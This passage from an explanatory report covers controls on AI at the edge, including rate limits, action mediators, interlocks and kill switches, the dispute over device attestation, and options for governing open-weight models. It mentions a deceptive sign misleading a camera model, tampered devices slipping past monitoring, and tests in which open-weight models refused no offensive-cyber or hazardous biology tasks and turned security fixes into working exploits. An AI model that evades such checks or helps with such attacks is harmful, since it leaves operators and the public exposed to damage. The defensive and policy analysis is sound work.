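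Automatic responses need a limit. If alarms rise from 1,000 to 40,000 within an hour, the operator is more likely to have published a wrong reference value than to have lost 39,000 cameras to an attacker. A rule might let the system isolate at most 200 cameras an hour without a person's approval. That rule would give more time to an attacker who had taken over thousands of cameras at once, so someone has to be on call to lift the limit. The operator could set a higher limit for restricting face-matching cameras, because staff can reverse a restriction quickly. No automatic rule should disable a device that someone relies on for safety.

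### Limits that still hold when monitoring fails

In the opening example, the check misses about five tampered cameras, or ten if the operator waits for two signals. An approved model can also make a dangerous mistake without setting off any alarm. The remaining protection is to limit what a device can do.

The mediator that Microsoft recommends placing between the model and anything it can affect applies such limits. Suppose the camera's model recommends opening the stockroom door for a delivery. The mediator works through these steps:

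1. It checks that opening a door is on its list of permitted actions.
2. It checks the details. This camera may open the stockroom but not the office, and only between seven and nine in the morning.
3. It checks how often the door has opened today.
4. If everything passes, it releases a credential that works for this one action.

The model never holds the credential, so a deceptive sign in front of the camera can't make the model reveal it, regardless of how confident the model is.

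A mediator on the camera constrains a misled model, but an attacker who controls the camera's operating system may be able to bypass it. A mediator in the door's controller keeps working even when the attacker fully controls the camera. The service that delivers alerts also needs a limit for the whole fleet, in addition to the limit on each device, because if each camera may send ten alerts an hour, 100 tampered cameras can send 24,000 false alerts a day.

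The mediator would still open the stockroom door for a thief at eight in the morning, so Microsoft wants serious actions to have a further safeguard, such as independent approval or an interlock (a device that physically prevents an unsafe combination).

The Canadian Centre asks organisations to examine every point where AI affects physical equipment, work out the worst outcome, and confirm that they have a fallback that doesn't depend on the AI. Its examples include emergency stops and spring-return valves. If someone tampered with the trigger of a pressure alarm, a mechanical relief valve, which nobody can change over the network, would still release the pressure.

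Choosing the safe state can be difficult. A door that unlocks when its controller fails lets people escape a fire but also lets thieves in. A stopped conveyor belt is usually safe, but a stopped ventilation fan may not be. The same response to a failed check can't suit every machine, so engineers who know the equipment should choose the response for each one before the AI goes into service.

Manual override is the last of these limits. The Centre recommends that kill switches work independently of the AI, that staff test them regularly, and that operators learn to recognise unreliable output and take control. Practice matters because people who have watched a machine work correctly for a year may hesitate when it fails. A stop button that software can't disable still needs physical protection if customers can reach it, because someone might press it without good reason.

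### Who decides what an acceptable device is

In the cases described so far, the operator decides which software passes the checks. The Canadian Centre advises organisations to allow only approved and signed software and models on their edge systems and, where they need more assurance, to issue credentials only to systems in a trusted state. Such restrictions cause little argument when the operator owns the devices, as when a factory applies them to its own equipment.

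Checks become contentious when the device belongs to someone else. Google defends its checks by pointing to the threats they can reveal. A bank can learn from them that a phone lacks recent security updates, that another app could capture the screen or control the phone, or that malware may be present. A bank that has to refund fraud victims has good reason to want this information. Google excludes genuine accessibility apps from the warning about screen access, which avoids unfairly flagging people who rely on them.

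GrapheneOS objects that the checks exclude phones that are modified but secure. Its operating system passes Google's basic verdict but not the "device" verdict, which requires a Google-certified system. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) reports the project's accusation that Google and Apple use such checks to protect their control over hardware and software. Neither company had publicly replied at the time. The restrictions also affect everyday payments. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the project knows of substitutes for Google's tap-to-pay service in several regions, but that North America, home to about 35 per cent of its users, remains the hardest place to find one.

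GrapheneOS has a good argument that these security checks are inconsistent, although it is an interested party and its claim to be far more secure than anything Google permits is its own assessment. Horne (2026) recounts in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* that the financial company Revolut cited security as its reason for restricting GrapheneOS while its app still supported Android 9, released in 2018. Google's "device" verdict has the same weakness because it does not depend on how old a phone's security updates are. A check that accepts a certified phone with years of unfixed flaws but rejects an up-to-date alternative system measures certification more than security.

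A practical alternative is Android's hardware attestation, which reports the fingerprint of the key that verified the operating system at start-up. An operator can keep a list of keys it accepts. GrapheneOS publishes its own signed list, with 21 entries, all for Google Pixel devices that still receive proper security updates. The attestation also identifies the app and gives the system's patch level, so the operator can require recent updates on every phone, whoever made its software.

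EPI, the company that runs Wero, disagrees. It says in a letter that hardware attestation can prove where a key came from but not that the app and operating system are intact. A customer posted the letter, and *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), the Chinese version of the anoni.net page, summarises it. EPI's claim understates what hardware attestation covers, since the signed record includes both the app's identity and the system's start-up state. EPI has a stronger case for preferring one token that combines many signals, because hardware attestation won't reveal that a remote-control app is viewing the screen.

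The alternative also gives more work to the operator, who has to add keys for new phones, judge each system that asks for inclusion, and explain refusals. GrapheneOS suggests accepting a phone that passes either hardware attestation or Google's check, so that phones with broken attestation aren't excluded. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker then has to defeat only the easier of the two checks.

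Repair workshops can run into a similar problem, because replacing a camera's main board may also replace its attestation key. The verifier will then reject the repaired camera until the maker registers the new key. A maker that earns money from its own repairs or from selling new cameras has little reason to hurry. It could promise to register replacement parts within a fixed time, free of charge.

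European regulators have not settled the matter. Under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology platforms treat competitors, the European Commission has specified how Google must open Android to rival AI assistants. Google may still protect its system on grounds of "integrity", and a commentary from Wolters Kluwer argues that the Commission's treatment of this term gives Google back some of the control the decision took away. In *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*, a user who had complained about Play Integrity posted the reply from the Commission's staff, who thanked the user and said they would take the information into account.

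Accepting reputable alternative systems would resolve much of the dispute. But an owner who builds and signs their own operating system presents a key that nobody else recognizes, so the operator can't tell whether the owner has improved the system or removed a content filter. This hardly matters for an app that shows train times, but when a model's filter protects other people, the operator has a fair reason to refuse. It is also reasonable for the owner to want a model that needs no operator's permission.

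### Open-weight models on private hardware

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with whatever software they choose. That copy has no credentials from a manufacturer, and no verifier is set up to check for evidence from it.

By December 2026, the best open-weight models were close to the best commercial ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

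Such models don't fit on phones. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 TB, about the combined memory of 44 top gaming graphics cards. A company or a well-funded group can run the model in a server room, but most individuals can't.

Individuals can run less capable but still substantial models. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that a single gaming card costing under 2,500 dollars could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that lag still holds, a good gaming computer can now run models as capable as those that only the leading companies had between December 2025 and June 2026. Epoch warned that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

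Much of this use is harmless or clearly beneficial. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that users can keep their data private and rely on a model that no provider can change or withdraw.

The same properties remove the provider's controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists monitoring, filters, user bans and withdrawal of the model among the measures that developers permanently lose at release. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability, and the models' own safeguards largely failed to impede the tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2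 refused none of the offensive-cyber or hazardous biology tasks in tests by the safety group SaferAI.

#### Testing before release and duties on distributors

Nobody can recall a published model, so some proposals would apply before publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that a model's degree of openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment. A draft US Senate bill would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The White House's voluntary framework with companies is much weaker. It covers cooperation before release and expressly leaves open models alone after release (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Testing before release can keep a dangerous model off an offline device only if the model's developer agrees to it, and several of the leading open-weight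 developers are in China.

Duties on distributors would apply to the sites and cloud companies that host models. The US government has considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, and The Decoder reports that it discussed sanctions and a trade blacklist before backing off for now. *Regulate, Don't Ban* instead proposes making market access depend on safety tests for all models, wherever they come from.

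Microsoft (2026) and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Another article from Just Security argues that export controls would force developers to identify their customers, which would destroy open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. These objections are strongest against a ban aimed at one country. A duty to test models before hosting them would be less burdensome, and could slow the spread of a dangerous release by making it harder to find. It would not affect copies already on private disks, which people could still transfer to offline devices by USB drive.

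#### Checks by online services

A model that sends email, buys goods or attacks a network has to use other people's services, and the operators of those services can set conditions for access. The closest existing example is reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. According to Android Authority, users may sometimes have to scan a code with a certified Android phone or an iPhone to prove that they are human.

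Such a check can slow down an automated agent that creates thousands of accounts. But it doesn't identify the model that is running, and a person can scan the code and then let the model continue. It also revives the dispute over certified devices, since someone with a GrapheneOS phone might lose access to much of the web. A service could avoid some of these problems by limiting risky actions from any new account, whether a person or a model controls it. None of these measures affects a model that works offline, such as one helping its owner plan a crime.

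#### Features in chips

The remaining option is to build the control into the processor. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, proposed that exported AI chips be able to verify their location. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a wider American interest in shaping what happens to chips after shipment, including limits on renting them remotely. A location check that depends on exchanging messages with a server won't work on a machine that never connects, though the missing replies may prompt an inspection.

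A lease enforced in hardware, under which a chip stops working unless its licence is renewed, is the only one of these proposals that could stop a model on an offline device after its owner had obtained the weights. The objections are serious. The lease would not cover chips people already own. A chip performs similar arithmetic for a medical model and a malicious one, so the licence would restrict the whole computer rather than particular uses. A clinic without a connection could lose its diagnostic tool when the licence expired, and whoever held the signing key could switch off machines across the world. Owners also have unlimited physical access to their chips, and researchers have already used such access to extract keys from protected processors. The case for such chips is therefore stronger for a few thousand large servers, which governments can count and inspect, than for phones and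 gaming computers.

Operators can still prepare for what these models make possible. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update (*Open-weight models*). It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A camera maker that copies open-source libraries into its firmware is exposed in the same way from the day a fix becomes public, so it has less time for a staged release.
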